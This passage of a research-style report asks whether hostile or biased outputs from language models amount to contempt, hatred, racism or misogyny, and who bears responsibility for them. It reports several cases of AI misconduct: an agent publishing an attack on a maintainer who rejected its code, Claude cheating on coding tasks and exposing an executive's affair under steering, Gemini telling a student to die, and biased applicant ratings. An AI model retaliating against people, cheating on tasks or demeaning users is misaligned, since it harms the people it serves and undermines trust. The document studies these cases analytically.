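In steering experiments, a single direction can make a model hostile in scenes that the researchers did not use to find that direction, and a single feature can turn a well-behaved model malicious on a wide range of questions. Hostile outputs in different situations can therefore share an internal cause, but that need not be their usual cause. Without steering, each may come from a narrower cause specific to its situation.

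The toxic persona feature comes closest to a common cause. When researchers deliberately trained models on bad data, the training made this feature more active, and subtracting it reduced the resulting behaviour. It makes sense to attribute the hostility of those models to a persona they had learned from stories about villains. Nobody has shown that the same feature causes rare insults from ordinary assistants, or messages such as the one Gemini sent to a student.

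Other kinds of hostile output seem more likely to have several causes than one. Either desperation or anger could lead Claude to make threats, and post-training weakened rudeness and malice at different stages in OLMo-3. The "us" and "them" circuits don't support a unified basis for group bias, but the models studied were too old and the measure too crude to rule one out.

None of these studies looked for a lasting state directed at a particular person or group, which is what contempt for lorry drivers would require. To look for one, a researcher could extract a direction from the assistant's unprompted demeaning remarks about drivers, check whether it was also active when the assistant marked down a driver's job application, and then subtract it. If the driver's mark recovered while other applicants' marks and the quality of the assistant's other work stayed the same, the insults and the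 unfair marks would probably have a common cause. If only the insults stopped, the assistant would have at least two separate habits that happened to affect the same people.

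## How far hostile output resembles human hatred and contempt

Even if researchers found a single internal cause for everything the assistant does to lorry drivers, they would need to know what contempt consists of in people to decide whether that cause resembles it, and psychologists disagree about what contempt is.

### Emotion, mood and sentiment

An emotion is a reaction to a particular event. When a car swerves in front of a cyclist, her pulse rises, she stares at the driver and she is ready to shout, but an hour later her anger has gone. A mood lasts longer and has no particular target, as when a man who slept badly snaps at everyone he meets until evening. A sentiment is a lasting evaluation of a particular person or group, such as love or hatred, and it gives rise to different emotions in different situations. (Text-analysis software uses the same word for the positive or negative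 tone of a passage.)

Hostile output resembles a mood when an assistant that has received ten abusive messages becomes rude about everything, including the user's dentist and the film he plans to see. An assistant that demeans only lorry drivers, in one new conversation after another, shows a pattern more like a sentiment.

The anthropologists Gervais and Fessler explain in *On the deep structure of social affect* how a sentiment produces so many emotions. A sentiment's core is an attitude, by which they mean a stored estimate of what someone is worth to the person who holds it. Schwitzgebel uses the word more broadly, for the whole pattern of dispositions. The attitude and an event together determine the emotion. For example, news of a man's death brings grief to someone who loved him and may bring pleasure to someone who hated him. Emotions can also change the attitude, as when repeated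 anger at a friend permanently lowers one's opinion of him.

### Contempt as a worked case

Contempt fits badly into lists of basic emotions. As Gervais and Fessler point out, it can last indefinitely, people describe it sometimes as cold and sometimes as "boiling inwardly", and it has no reliable facial expression. In one experiment, people chose "contempt" as the label for a neutral face when "neutral" was not an option.

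Gervais and Fessler explain these oddities by equating contempt with a lack of respect. We lose respect for someone who proves incompetent, unreliable or dishonest, and come to see him as worthless and beneath us. The emotions that protect a valued relationship, such as compassion, guilt and shame, then weaken towards him, and we become more likely to feel anger, disgust and mocking amusement.

On this account, the woman who despises her former business partner would be unmoved if he fell ill. She would feel no guilt if she overcharged him, and no shame if he caught her lying, because his opinion of her does not matter to her. If he spilled a drink on her coat, she would be far angrier than she would be with a friend. Her contempt could therefore look cold or hot, depending on whether an observer saw her hear about his illness or react to the spilled drink.

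On this account, hatred differs from contempt. People who hate someone see him as a continuing threat or competitor, and are motivated to harm him and enjoy his misfortunes. Contempt makes people willing to exploit him, or to lash out if he gets in their way, but it doesn't make them want to hurt him for its own sake. If the woman celebrates when her former partner's new company goes bankrupt, she hates him as well as despising him.

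The assistant that marks down drivers' applications and belittles them in stories therefore looks more contemptuous than hateful. So does much of the text that model judges label "evil", because the harm in it is a means to an end.

Fischer and Giner-Sorolla dispute this account, holding that contempt is a distinct emotion that can become attached to the idea of a person. They think contempt reduces anger, whereas Gervais and Fessler predict that it makes anger more likely. Experiments on how people react when provoked by someone they despise could help decide between the two views. Adair and Carruthers object that the attitude alone causes the reactions and that the sentiment is not a further cause. Gervais and Fessler largely concede this, but keep the term "sentiment" because the whole network of reactions determines how a relationship goes. In a model, researchers would need to check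 for both the attitude and the network. Steering might reveal a stored low rating of lorry drivers, but only tests in varied situations could show that different reactions follow from it.

### Which kind of respect contempt withholds

If contempt is an absence of respect, it matters which kind of respect is absent. Mason (2017), in *Contempt as the absence of appraisal, not recognition, respect*, argues that Gervais and Fessler conflate two kinds. People earn appraisal respect through their good qualities, whereas everyone is owed recognition respect as a person. Gervais and Fessler had suggested that in a culture committed to everyone's dignity, only people whom everyone considers depraved remain legitimate targets of contempt. Mason replies that this conclusion does not follow for either kind of respect. In such a culture, withholding recognition respect would never be legitimate, because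 even depraved people have dignity, while withholding appraisal respect could be legitimate towards people with ordinary faults.

Gervais and Fessler answer that they are describing how people behave, not how they should behave. When people think badly enough of someone, they often stop treating him as a person, so losing one kind of respect can lead to losing the other.

Mason's distinction separates two of the hostile outputs discussed earlier. "You are too stupid for this job" withholds appraisal respect, because it rates the user's ability low. Gemini's message telling a student to die withholds recognition respect, because it denies that his life matters. A researcher could score the two separately by checking whether a model that rates someone's abilities low still gives that person honest answers and warnings of danger.

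Mason also distinguishes reactive from nonreactive contempt. People with reactive contempt call its target to account, as protesters did in January 2017 when they condemned Donald Trump for sexism and racism. People with nonreactive contempt treat its target as beyond reform and not worth arguing with. An assistant that scolds a user for repeating a question would resemble the reactive kind, while one that quietly gives shorter and more careless answers would resemble the nonreactive kind, which a count of insults would miss.

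### Whether anger and hatred have to be felt

William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of bodily changes caused by perceiving something exciting. On this theory, a system that feels nothing cannot be angry. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, calls this reasoning the "naïve argument" and tries to refute it by considering people who control their emotions.

One of Vaidya's examples is Carlos, who is angry with someone who has wronged him. Carlos can use breathing practice to slow his heart and get rid of almost all of the feeling while still judging that the other person harmed him. He could even act on that judgement later. Because the judgement remains, Vaidya concludes that Carlos is still angry, and that neither the feeling nor the bodily state is essential to anger. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose view is similar, says that an angry person believes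 someone has willingly done significant damage to her or to someone close to her, and that it would be right to punish whoever did it.

Vaidya applies this argument only to some emotions, because he thinks rage and compassion have to be felt. He also does not claim that current language models can be angry, because he thinks a machine would need general intelligence and access consciousness. Access consciousness is the ability to use information in reasoning and action, whether or not one feels anything.

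A defender of James can say that Carlos has only reduced his anger, since he still feels a little of it. Vaidya replies that some people could learn to remove the feeling altogether. Even then, the defender has a stronger reply, which is that Carlos's exercises may only mask his disposition to feel angry. If he stopped the exercises and thought about what happened, he would probably seethe. His case would then show that anger can exist while nobody is feeling it, as it can in a sleeping person, but not that it can exist in a system that could never feel it.

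The judgement alone also seems not enough for anger. A woman who has forgiven her brother may still believe that he deliberately did her serious harm and deserved to be punished, yet she is no longer angry. Feeling could distinguish her from Carlos, but so could his readiness to retaliate, which she lacks. Someone defending unfelt anger can therefore say that anger requires both the judgement and that readiness. This makes anger a pattern of dispositions, so we have to ask again, as we did with Schwitzgebel's profiles of attitudes, whether such a pattern can count without its felt part.

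Vaidya's view also has trouble with the opposite case, such as a man who is terrified on a bridge he knows is safe. Vaidya says this man need not have the emotion of fear, only the feelings that usually come with it, because he judges that there is nothing to fear. Most people would surely say he is afraid.

Vaidya admits that anyone who thinks all emotions are essentially feelings can reject his conclusion. His argument gives some support to the idea of unfelt anger but does not refute James. It gives less support to the idea of unfelt hatred, because enjoying someone's misfortune is harder to reduce to a judgement.

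### Comparing a person and a model

Hatred and contempt have several components, and a model may share only some of them. The table assumes that the model is not sentient and that its stored memory consists of records it can read in later conversations.

| Component in people | In one conversation | With stored memory |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed target, tracked over time | Yes | Yes |
| Memory of what the target did | Yes | Yes, as a record |
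| Emotions that vary with the target's fortunes | Partly | Possible |
| Willingness to bear costs to harm the target | Unclear | Possible, if the system has something to lose |
| Spread into attention and planning | Partly | Possible, but unreliable |
| Bodily arousal | No | No |
| Feeling | No, by assumption | No, by assumption |

A network can keep a low rating of a well-known group from one conversation to the next because training has fixed its associations with the group's name. It has no such associations with the spreadsheet user. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model has no memory between calls. It can therefore recognise this user next week only if the service stores information about him and supplies it again.

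Even with a fixed target, the comparison is imperfect, because in Gervais and Fessler's account the attitude is an estimate of what someone is worth *to the person who holds it*. The former business partner cost the woman money. No lorry driver has harmed the assistant, so its low rating of drivers is more like a ranking it has picked up from other people.

Agents that play repeated games with a partner come closer, because the partner can make them lose points. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested agents in social dilemmas, games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to exploit the others. It paired "forgivers", agents with a history length of 2, with "grudge-holders", agents with a history length of 80. The forgivers kept trying to restore trust while the grudge-holders chose not to cooperate. In one setting, a forgiver facing two grudge-holders cooperated 33 percentage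 points more often than they did.

The researchers attribute the effect to the memory's contents, not its length, so the agents were evidently responding to the record of earlier play. But the nickname "grudge-holder" doesn't establish that they held grudges, since an agent that has read about many betrayals may expect another one and protect itself. To find evidence of a grudge, researchers could make the partner completely reliable and see whether the agent keeps punishing it even after starting to predict cooperation.

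Reactions to a target's fortunes would help distinguish hatred from contempt. Someone who hates a rival is pleased when he fails and angry when he succeeds, while someone who feels only contempt for him should be indifferent to both. An experimenter could build on the emotion-concept experiments on Claude by telling a model that someone had cheated it, then reporting that the person's company had won a prize or gone bankrupt. If news of the bankruptcy activated representations of pleasure more than the same news about a stranger did, the pattern would resemble hatred. If both reports had less effect than the same reports about a stranger, the pattern would resemble contempt.

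People who hate someone will sometimes accept a loss to hurt that person. The agents that favoured their own group when dividing points lost nothing by doing so. Claude's exposure of the executive's affair, under strong steering towards anger, looks more like hatred, because a person who did this would give up an advantage to hurt someone. It is less clear that Claude gave up anything, since the advantage may have mattered only within the scenario.

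Human hatred also affects what people notice and plan. There is some evidence that a model's dispositions can likewise affect more than its tone, since steering Claude towards desperation made it cheat on programming tasks. But the information an agent remembers does not always affect what it does. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) separately tests whether an agent remembers a user's preference and whether it acts on that preference. In one example, an agent remembers that a user has a pollen allergy but ignores this when planning a spring outing. An agent might similarly remember that a user had insulted it and still treat the user as before.

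A language model has no pulse or muscles. This matters a great deal for rage but much less for cold contempt, since Gervais and Fessler hold that people can consider an attitude without any bodily arousal. Nussbaum similarly argues that if she had discovered that her pulse stayed below sixty throughout her mourning, she would have had no reason to conclude that she was not grieving.

### Emotion-like states without character

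A model could have several of these components and still lack what Aristotle would have called a character. Zare (2026) argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that this is true of current language models, whose representations of emotion concepts affect their behaviour but do not form a lasting way of being that belongs to the system.

Aristotle distinguished passing emotions (*pathē*) from a settled disposition (*hexis*) to feel and act well or badly. Two people may answer an insult politely, one because he has trained himself to take insults calmly and the other because he is holding back his fury. Only the calm man has the virtue. Aristotle also thought people acquire such dispositions through practice, so someone who repeatedly gives way to spite becomes spiteful.

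Zare sets three conditions for character. The system must have something at stake, meaning that changes in its own condition limit what it can do. Its past must accumulate and alter how it responds. And it must have a model of itself that ties its history to lasting values. A text report of a low battery does not meet the first condition, because the system can ignore it, but a battery that is actually running out could. So could a fixed number of tool calls, if the agent must stop when they run out. This suggests a better test of whether an agent will harm someone even at a loss to itself, in which it can do the harm only by using up calls that it needs to finish its own task.

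Zare describes an agent's behaviour over successive interactions with two equations:

xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, cₜ)

aₜ = π(xₜ, ĉₜ)

Here xₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, cₜ is the actual context, ĉₜ is the agent's estimate of that context and aₜ is its action. F describes how the state changes, and π describes how the agent chooses an action. An agent might snap at a user because it mistook a friendly joke for an insult, which is an error in ĉₜ. If it recognised the joke and snapped anyway, the cause would be its state or how it acts on that state, though the hostile reply could be the same. Zare treats vice as a stable tendency to return to inappropriate states, so a single misreading would not be a vice.

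Memory is the condition that developers can most easily try to meet. An office agent with a memory file might record on Monday that a user called Tom threw away its report and called it useless. On Friday it might help everyone else promptly but leave Tom's request until last. The agent seems to resent Tom, and Zare says resentment involves a remembered injury. But Zare distinguishes a log that the agent reads from a memory that has changed the agent itself, and proposes checking whether the agent still behaves differently when nobody inserts the relevant memory.

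An agent whose network never changes after training must fail the strictest version of this test. If someone removed every record that Monday's quarrel had affected, the network would receive the same input as if the quarrel had never happened, so its tendencies towards Tom would be the same.

A milder version would be more informative. Suppose the agent's project notes now list Tom as "unreliable", and someone deletes only the account of the quarrel. The low rating would remain, and the agent would keep delaying Tom's requests because of it. Gervais and Fessler say that human attitudes also outlast the events that formed them, and that people may know their opinion of someone without knowing where it came from. A memory file could therefore provide the core of a sentiment in their sense, even if it fell short of Zare's standard for character.

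An incident in February 2026 shows how hard it is to judge a real case. According to Willison (2026), an autonomous agent running on OpenClaw submitted a small code improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh described the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy and later apologised.

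The post attacked Shambaugh specifically, after he had rejected the agent's work, so it looks more like resentment than a random insult does. However, the rejection and the attack were part of one continuing task, and the agent could have written the post from its recent context without any lasting grudge. Its operator's instructions could also explain the tone. Evidence of resentment would have to come from the agent's memory and instructions, and from how it treated Shambaugh in later, unrelated work.

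Zare's main claim, that emotion-like states can occur without a stable character, is plausible for current models. It fits with the work of Sofroniew and colleagues, who found no lasting record of the Assistant's emotional state. Zare also cites a 2024 study by Kovač and colleagues, which found that the values models expressed became less stable as conversations grew longer. But Taubenfeld and colleagues obtained consistent advice from 25 models, which indicates that some traits are more stable than others. A model can also have a stable hostile disposition without meeting any of Zare's conditions.

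Character may not require all three conditions, and Zare acknowledges having argued that it does without demonstrating it. A spiteful man who loses the ability to form new memories at fifty may stay spiteful for the rest of his life, though nothing that happens to him will make him more or less so. This suggests that people need a continuing history to develop a character but perhaps not to keep one. Someone who thinks models can have a hostile character could then argue that training does for a model what the first fifty years did for the man. Zare could reply that the man lived through those years, whereas a network trained on other people's quarrels had no experiences of its own.

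Adding more storage may not make an agent capable of resentment either. Zare accepts the view of Incao, Sciutti and Gallagher that a person's continuity depends on a basic, ongoing awareness of her own activity, and that autobiographical memory is built on top of this awareness. If they are right, an agent could have a perfect record of every slight and still lack the kind of past that resentment requires.

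### Limits of design and limits of feeling

Most of the missing components are absent because of how developers build current systems. An agent could update its network after each conversation, so that a quarrel would have a lasting effect on it even if someone deleted the records. A robot could have a battery that it needs to protect and sensors that make it react faster to threats. A machine with both features could track an enemy for years, drain its battery to harm him and put this goal ahead of all others. None of this requires feeling, and if the working assumption holds, building it would not produce any.

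A lack of feeling affects hatred and contempt differently. A machine without feelings could look for news of its enemy's failures and try to cause more of them, but it would take no pleasure in them. That pleasure is one of the main differences between hatred and contempt, so the only part of hatred the machine would have is the pursuit of harm. On James's theory, it would have no emotion at all.

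Contempt often consists in not feeling compassion or guilt. A system that feels nothing lacks these feelings towards everyone, so its lack of compassion for lorry drivers does not single them out. Gervais and Fessler similarly say that an animal species with no capacity for respect shows only "pseudo-contempt" when it is indifferent to others of its kind. If respect has to be felt, the assistant is in the same position. But if respect can consist in taking people's interests into account and deferring to their knowledge, the assistant could show respect for teachers and withhold it from drivers, and a researcher would need to find this contrast.

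## Calling a language model racist, contemptuous or malicious

Suppose a researcher tests an assistant on job applicants, prospective tenants and characters in stories, and it rates those with Turkish surnames below otherwise identical people in every test. If she calls the assistant racist, rather than just reporting that it rates Turkish people lower, she condemns something as well as describing what she found, and most people who hear her will want to know whom to blame. Philosophers call words that both describe and evaluate "thick" terms. When we apply such a term to a person, the description and the condemnation usually go together, but for a system that feels nothing we have to examine them separately.

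In everyday speech, "racist" and "contemptuous" don't always imply a feeling, but "malicious" refers to a motive. We call a law racist without supposing that it feels anything, and we call a letter contemptuous because of how it reads. When engineers call a computer virus malicious, the malice is its author's. An assistant's reply can therefore be contemptuous in tone even if nobody despises the user. "Malicious" would most easily fit a non-sentient assistant if someone had built or instructed it to hurt people, and the word would then describe that person's motive.

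### Racism as belief, behaviour or ill will

The philosopher Neil Levy believes that the races are equal, but he shows moderate bias against Black people on the Implicit Association Test. In *Am I A Racist?*, he asks whether the word "racist" applies to people like him. He tries out three standards from theories that define racism mainly by what someone believes, does or feels.

Whether the belief standard covers implicit attitudes depends on whether they are beliefs. Beliefs respond to evidence and combine with other beliefs in reasoning, but implicit attitudes do so only inconsistently. Gregg, Seibt and Banaji told people that the members of one invented group mostly behaved well and those of another mostly behaved badly, then said that they had mixed the groups up. People's stated opinions reversed, but their implicit attitudes did not. In a separate experiment, people preferred drinks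 sweetened from a jar labelled as sugar to drinks sweetened from one labelled "not sodium cyanide, not poison", as if they had partly missed the "not".

Levy concludes that implicit attitudes fall between associations and beliefs. People will pay extra for a jumper that a celebrity has worn, but they offer less once it has been washed. A simple association between the jumper and the celebrity does not explain this drop.

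The behaviour standard gives a similar result, because implicit bias only weakly predicts what people do. Two large reviews found correlations of 0.148 and 0.236 between test scores and behaviour, so the scores account for roughly 2 to 6 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Explicit attitudes predict behaviour much better. Even so, Levy warns that a small effect across a large population can produce thousands of acts of discrimination a day.

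The philosopher Jorge Garcia defends the third standard, on which racism is mainly hatred or ill will towards people because of their race, with callous indifference as a less central form. The feelings that go with implicit bias are mostly mild anxiety or disgust. Levy points out that someone can feel these towards a person and still wish them well, which is much harder with hatred.

On all three standards, he concludes that people like him are clearly not racists in the full sense but that saying only this would be misleading, so he calls them "a little bit racist".

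The assistant that rates Turkish people lower does worse than Levy on the behaviour standard, because his explicit belief in equality guides most of what he does. If the assistant affirms equality when asked but rates Turkish people lower in every test, the principle it affirms guides little else that it does. On some behavioural theories, the assistant still wouldn't be racist. The historian George Fredrickson held that racism exists only when one ethnic group or historical community dominates, excludes or tries to eliminate another. An assistant belongs to no such group, so on his theory it could only be a means by which one group excludes another. Lawrence Blum's theory applies to the assistant more easily, because he holds that treating a racial group as inferior is racism even without antipathy.

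To apply the belief standard, the researcher could adapt the experiment with the invented groups. She would give the assistant a file in which one group behaves badly, tell it that the file had swapped the groups, and check whether its ratings reversed both in direct answers and in a separate hiring task. She would then give it strong evidence about the Turkish applicants. If its low ratings persisted, she would have a case for attributing to it a racist belief, or at least what Schwitzgebel calls a belief*. If they did not persist, the assistant might not count as racist under Kwame Anthony Appiah's early theory, which requires a racist's beliefs to irrationally resist contrary evidence. A language model could also accept the correction fully and still return to the low rating in the next conversation, because its weights have not changed. Appiah's theory was not written for a believer that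 forgets every correction, and it is unclear whether returning to the low rating counts as resistance.

The case against the assistant is weakest on the standard of ill will. If it feels nothing, it does not hate Turkish people, and it is no more indifferent to them than to anyone else. Someone could define ill will as a readiness to harm people for no other gain, but the tests of group bias discussed earlier did not distinguish such a readiness from favouritism towards another group.

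All three standards apply to individuals. Levy sets aside institutional racism, which consists of structures and practices rather than anyone's attitudes. He also mentions Joshua Glasgow's theory that racism is disrespect, which Glasgow developed partly to cover institutions that plausibly have no attitudes. An assistant that screens a million applications resembles a hiring policy at least as much as it resembles a recruiter. We can call it racist in the institutional sense without deciding whether it believes anything, though we would then be using the word as we do when we call a law racist.

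### Whether a formula can be racist

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias" in *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), an article for The Spectator. He argued that machine-learning algorithms are complex formulas with no knowledge of race or gender, so they can no more be racist than y = ax + b can.

In *The Technology of Outrage*, Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) reply to Domingos's claim that algorithms cannot be biased by combining it with his claim that the human brain runs a general learning algorithm. If people are algorithms and algorithms cannot be biased, then people cannot be biased, which is absurd. They suggest it would be more plausible to say that a general learning algorithm has no *social* bias before it receives any data. That weaker claim does not cover a trained model, which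 has already received its data.

Domingos's own formula illustrates the difference. Suppose past recruiters gave equally qualified applicants an average score of 66 if they had Turkish surnames and 70 if they did not. A programmer sets x to 1 for a Turkish surname and 0 for any other, and fits the formula to these scores:

y = −4x + 70

The formula favoured nobody until a and b were fitted, because they could have had any values. It now deducts four points from every Turkish applicant. It has no concept of race, since x is only a number, but it still disadvantages these applicants. Deleting x may not help them, because a postcode can carry much of the same information.

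People who call an assistant racist are talking about the trained model and what it does, not the procedure used to fit it. Domingos is right that this procedure is not itself hostile to Turkish people, since with different scores it would have produced a model that favoured them.

Bridewell and colleagues agree with Domingos on one point, that AI systems do not have prejudices as people do. They argue that to be biased as a person can be, a system must represent its alternatives explicitly, work out which fit its norms, choose on that basis, and carry out the choice intentionally. They propose keeping "bias" as a technical word for both people and machines and reserving "prejudice" for people. They also cite the psychologist Gordon Allport, who held that someone who can correct mistaken judgements given new evidence is not prejudiced. An AI system, they say, cannot correct its judgements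 until a person reprograms or retrains it.

That claim about AI systems now looks too strong. Current assistants can list options, compare them with a written policy and revise a recommendation when a user points out a mistake, without retraining. Whether they do any of this intentionally is still disputed. To guard against biased decisions, Bridewell and colleagues recommend adding a second stage to AI systems that checks each option against norms of fairness. This stage would, they note, supply the first three capacities on their list, so by their criteria it would also bring a system closer to being capable of prejudice.

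### Misogyny without hatred

Many people would define misogyny as hatred of women, which the philosopher Kate Manne calls the "naive conception" in her book *Down Girl*. If misogyny is a feeling, each man seems to be the best authority on whether he is a misogynist. The Nation's *What Misogyny Does* illustrates this problem with men who apologised after women accused them of mistreatment. Some of these men said they had the utmost respect for women.

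Manne instead defines misogyny by what it does to women. In *It Takes Many Kinds to Dismantle a Patriarchal Village*, an interview with Cleary, she says that catcalling, online trolling and strangulation all serve to police women. Guernica's *Why Misogyny Isn't Really About Hating Women* summarises her as proposing that misogyny corrects women who fail to give men what men believe they are due. On this account, misogyny is the hostility women face, whatever its perpetrators feel.

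Her account lets us call a pattern of output misogynistic even if the model feels nothing. Suppose an assistant helps men draft firm requests for a pay rise but tells women who ask for the same help that they sound ungrateful and should be more patient. The women face hostility for asking for something men ask for freely, and that hostility discourages them. A researcher could test for this by sending identical requests under men's and women's names, without examining the model's internal states.

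We can't infer from Manne's account of misogyny that the assistant hates women, because she separates misogyny from hatred. The account also doesn't cover every difference in treatment. An assistant that ranks women slightly lower as engineers treats them unfairly, but it isn't obviously punishing them for defying what is expected of women. We also can't define malice by its effect on victims, because calling an act malicious is a claim about why someone did it. The effect can at most be evidence for that claim.

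### Véliz's argument from sentience

Even if a model's output is racist or misogynistic, the model may not deserve blame for it. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that no algorithm can deserve blame unless it is sentient, by which she means at least able to feel pleasure and pain. A moral zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves just like a moral agent but feels nothing. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

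1. A moral agent must be autonomous, meaning able to govern itself and respond to reasons, and accountable, meaning answerable to others for what it does.
2. Autonomy requires values of one's own, and a being that feels nothing cannot value anything.
3. Accountability requires understanding what it is to hurt someone, and this takes some experience of pain.
4. Algorithms are not sentient.
5. Therefore, algorithms are not moral agents.

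The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders reject the opening premise's definition of a moral agent. They hold that something is morally accountable if it is the source of good or evil, and that only moral *responsibility* requires the right mental states. An assistant that insults a user would then be accountable for the insult but not responsible for it. Véliz replies that morality consists in evaluating agents, so identifying something as a moral agent already treats it as open to praise and blame. Her reply seems right here, because a user who knows that the assistant is accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense knows where the insult came from but not whether to resent it.

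Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, disputes the link between feeling and valuing. A teacher may want a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, and this desire need not feel like anything. It is a desire because of how it combines with her beliefs to produce action. On this view, a system without consciousness could also want people to do well. Véliz would answer that a robot that carries someone's shopping is only following an instruction, since aching arms do not matter to it. She also says that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with reasons. That was more convincing in 2021 than it is now, because people can change an assistant's recommendation by arguing with it, although this does not prove that the assistant cares about the outcome.

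The argument's central claim is that understanding harm requires having felt pain. Véliz imagines a moral zombie standing on someone's foot. The zombie moves when the person says it hurts, but Véliz doubts that it moves for that reason, because it has never felt pain. Semler replies that we have a third-person concept of pain as well as a first-person one. She argues that the zombie can know that people in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is bad, which is enough for it to know what to do. She points out that we think it is wrong to hurt an octopus even though we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

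But we have suffered in other ways, and Véliz requires only some acquaintance with pain, not every kind. Semler acknowledges that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness and that her view is partly speculative, but she thinks the other side must explain why a little experience of pain should make so much difference. Neither has settled whether it does, and the rest of their disagreement depends on the answer.

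In *Moral Zombies*, a summary of Véliz's paper, Barrow (2022) points out that in practice nobody can check from outside whether algorithms are sentient, so if liability depends on sentience, we could assign liability wrongly without ever finding out. Véliz says that we cannot prove rocks are not sentient either, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms are. Barrow notes that rocks do not affect people's lives as algorithms do, so mistakes about algorithms would matter more. This report takes it as a working assumption that algorithms are not sentient.

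Véliz also argues on practical grounds that if we blame algorithms, the people who made and used them will escape blame. This is a real danger, but it does not show that algorithms are not agents. When a bank clerk steals from a customer, his guilt does not excuse the manager who ignored the warnings.

Semler's argument would not show that today's assistants are blameworthy even if it succeeded. She argues only that a non-conscious moral agent is possible, and she says that simple chatbots do not qualify. She also accepts that her argument will not persuade people who think responsibility depends on emotions. On their view, blaming someone partly means demanding that he feel guilt, and it would be pointless to demand this of a system that cannot feel it.

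### Beliefs that wrong people

Blame usually concerns what someone said or did. Philosophers who study the ethics of belief ask whether a belief can be morally wrong in itself. Ma and Valton (2023) extend this question to machines in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*. They count a state as a belief if it disposes a system to reason and act as though something were true. Readers who find this definition too broad can substitute "belief-like state", and Ma and Valton think this would change little in their argument.

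Their main concern is profiling, which means forming a belief about an individual from a generalisation about a group. Their central case is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose record consisted of four juvenile misdemeanours. Vernon Prater, a White man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third, got a 3.

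Both authors think that an unjust sentence based on such a score would wrong Borden. One of them also finds it intuitive that the score would wrong her even if nobody ever saw it or acted on it, but the other does not. The idea that a belief can itself wrong someone comes from the philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, who call it "doxastic wronging". They argue that we owe someone an apology only if we have wronged her, and that we owe apologies for prejudiced beliefs even when we have kept them to ourselves.

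The test of apology works less well for machines. Suppose an assistant rates a Turkish applicant as dishonest, but the employer cancels the vacancy and deletes the file unread. If the applicant found out, she might reasonably want an apology from the employer or from the company that built the assistant. The assistant could easily generate an apology, but that would hardly be what she was owed. So her complaint is better evidence that someone treated her carelessly than that the assistant's belief wronged her.

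Ma and Valton's more practical proposal, which does not depend on that intuition, is that a system should need stronger evidence for a belief when a mistake would do more harm. A program might report a 75 per cent chance of flu after a single review of symptoms, but should wait for further tests before it is equally confident about cancer. By the same principle, an assistant should need much better evidence to rate an applicant as dishonest than to guess which languages she speaks, and her surname would not be nearly enough to rate her as dishonest.

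They also suggest that a system may owe people certain beliefs. A program that provides therapy to someone with low self-esteem may owe it to her to believe that she deserves respect. If so, a contemptuous reply would be a failure whether or not the program despised her.

### Insults that nobody intends

Véliz writes that moral zombies could insult, betray and threaten people, although they would not act from a desire to hurt. Whether they could literally insult someone depends on what an insult is.

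A person can insult someone without intending to hurt him or express a low opinion of him. A host who tells a guest that her English is surprisingly good may mean it as a compliment, and she can still reasonably feel insulted. But the host meant to say what he said, and it revealed his low expectations. If a language model has no intentions or opinions, neither is true of its output. One could then say that "You are too stupid for this job" is no more an insult than a parrot squawking "idiot" at a visitor, and that the spreadsheet user is mistaken if he thinks something has insulted him.

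Alternatively, insulting someone might be a matter of convention, as resigning is. An employee who hands in a signed letter of resignation has resigned, even if he only meant to frighten his boss. Similarly, "you" followed by an insulting noun would count as an insult when said to a person in ordinary circumstances. This excludes actors and translators, and perhaps the parrot, which is not taking part in a conversation. The assistant's case is different because it was answering the user's question and its "you" referred to him. But convention does not explain polite contempt, such as the suggestion that a colleague who is comfortable with numbers should take over, which contains no conventional insult.

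A standard based on effect would cover that case too. Under it, a reply is an insult if a reasonable person in the user's position would find it demeaning. Without the word "reasonable", any correction would count as an insult to a user vain enough to mind it. Glasgow's idea that institutions can be disrespectful without having attitudes would fit this standard well.

For a language model, the standard based on effect seems the most useful, because it covers both crude and polite insults and doesn't require us to find an intention. The user still has less to resent than if a person had insulted him, and he has reason to feel less hurt once he learns that nobody formed a low opinion of him. But if the assistant posted its remark where his colleagues could read it, the damage to his reputation would not depend on anyone's intention.

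### Who answers for the harm

Accounts of moral responsibility usually begin with a person whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that technology complicates this. In the case of the Turkish applicants, a developer trained the assistant, an employer deployed it to screen applications, and a recruiter followed its ranking.

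The positions above agree more about who is responsible than about whether the assistant is racist. Véliz blames the people who designed, programmed, commissioned and implemented the system, and those who were supposed to supervise it. Ma and Valton generally hold designers or deployers responsible at present, though they speculate that future systems with more control over their own beliefs might be responsible themselves. Semler's argument also allows for a machine to be responsible, but only one far more capable than a simple chatbot. Domingos's view also places responsibility on people because, as Bridewell and colleagues observe, the claim that algorithms cannot be biased shifts responsibility for any bias to whoever develops, validates and deploys them.

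Levy sets standards for when "racist" is accurate and treats blame as a separate question. He says that a full assessment of a biased person depends partly on how the person acquired the bias and whether they have tried to change it or keep it from affecting what they do. An assistant that feels nothing may be unable to try in the relevant sense, but its developer can test for the bias and retrain the model. On Manne's account, a company whose assistant gives women hostile replies cannot answer their complaint by pointing out that nobody who works there hates women.

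Each party's share of the responsibility depends on what it could have foreseen and changed. If the assistant marks down Turkish surnames for every employer, the developer had the best chance to notice. If it does so only under one employer's instructions, that employer should answer for it. A single company can be both developer and deployer, as xAI was when its own instructions contributed to Grok's antisemitic posts. The recruiter has less control, but she can still question the assistant's decisions. If she tells an applicant that there is nothing she can do, she has given up that control, like the loan officer Bridewell and colleagues describe, who says the same to a rejected customer.

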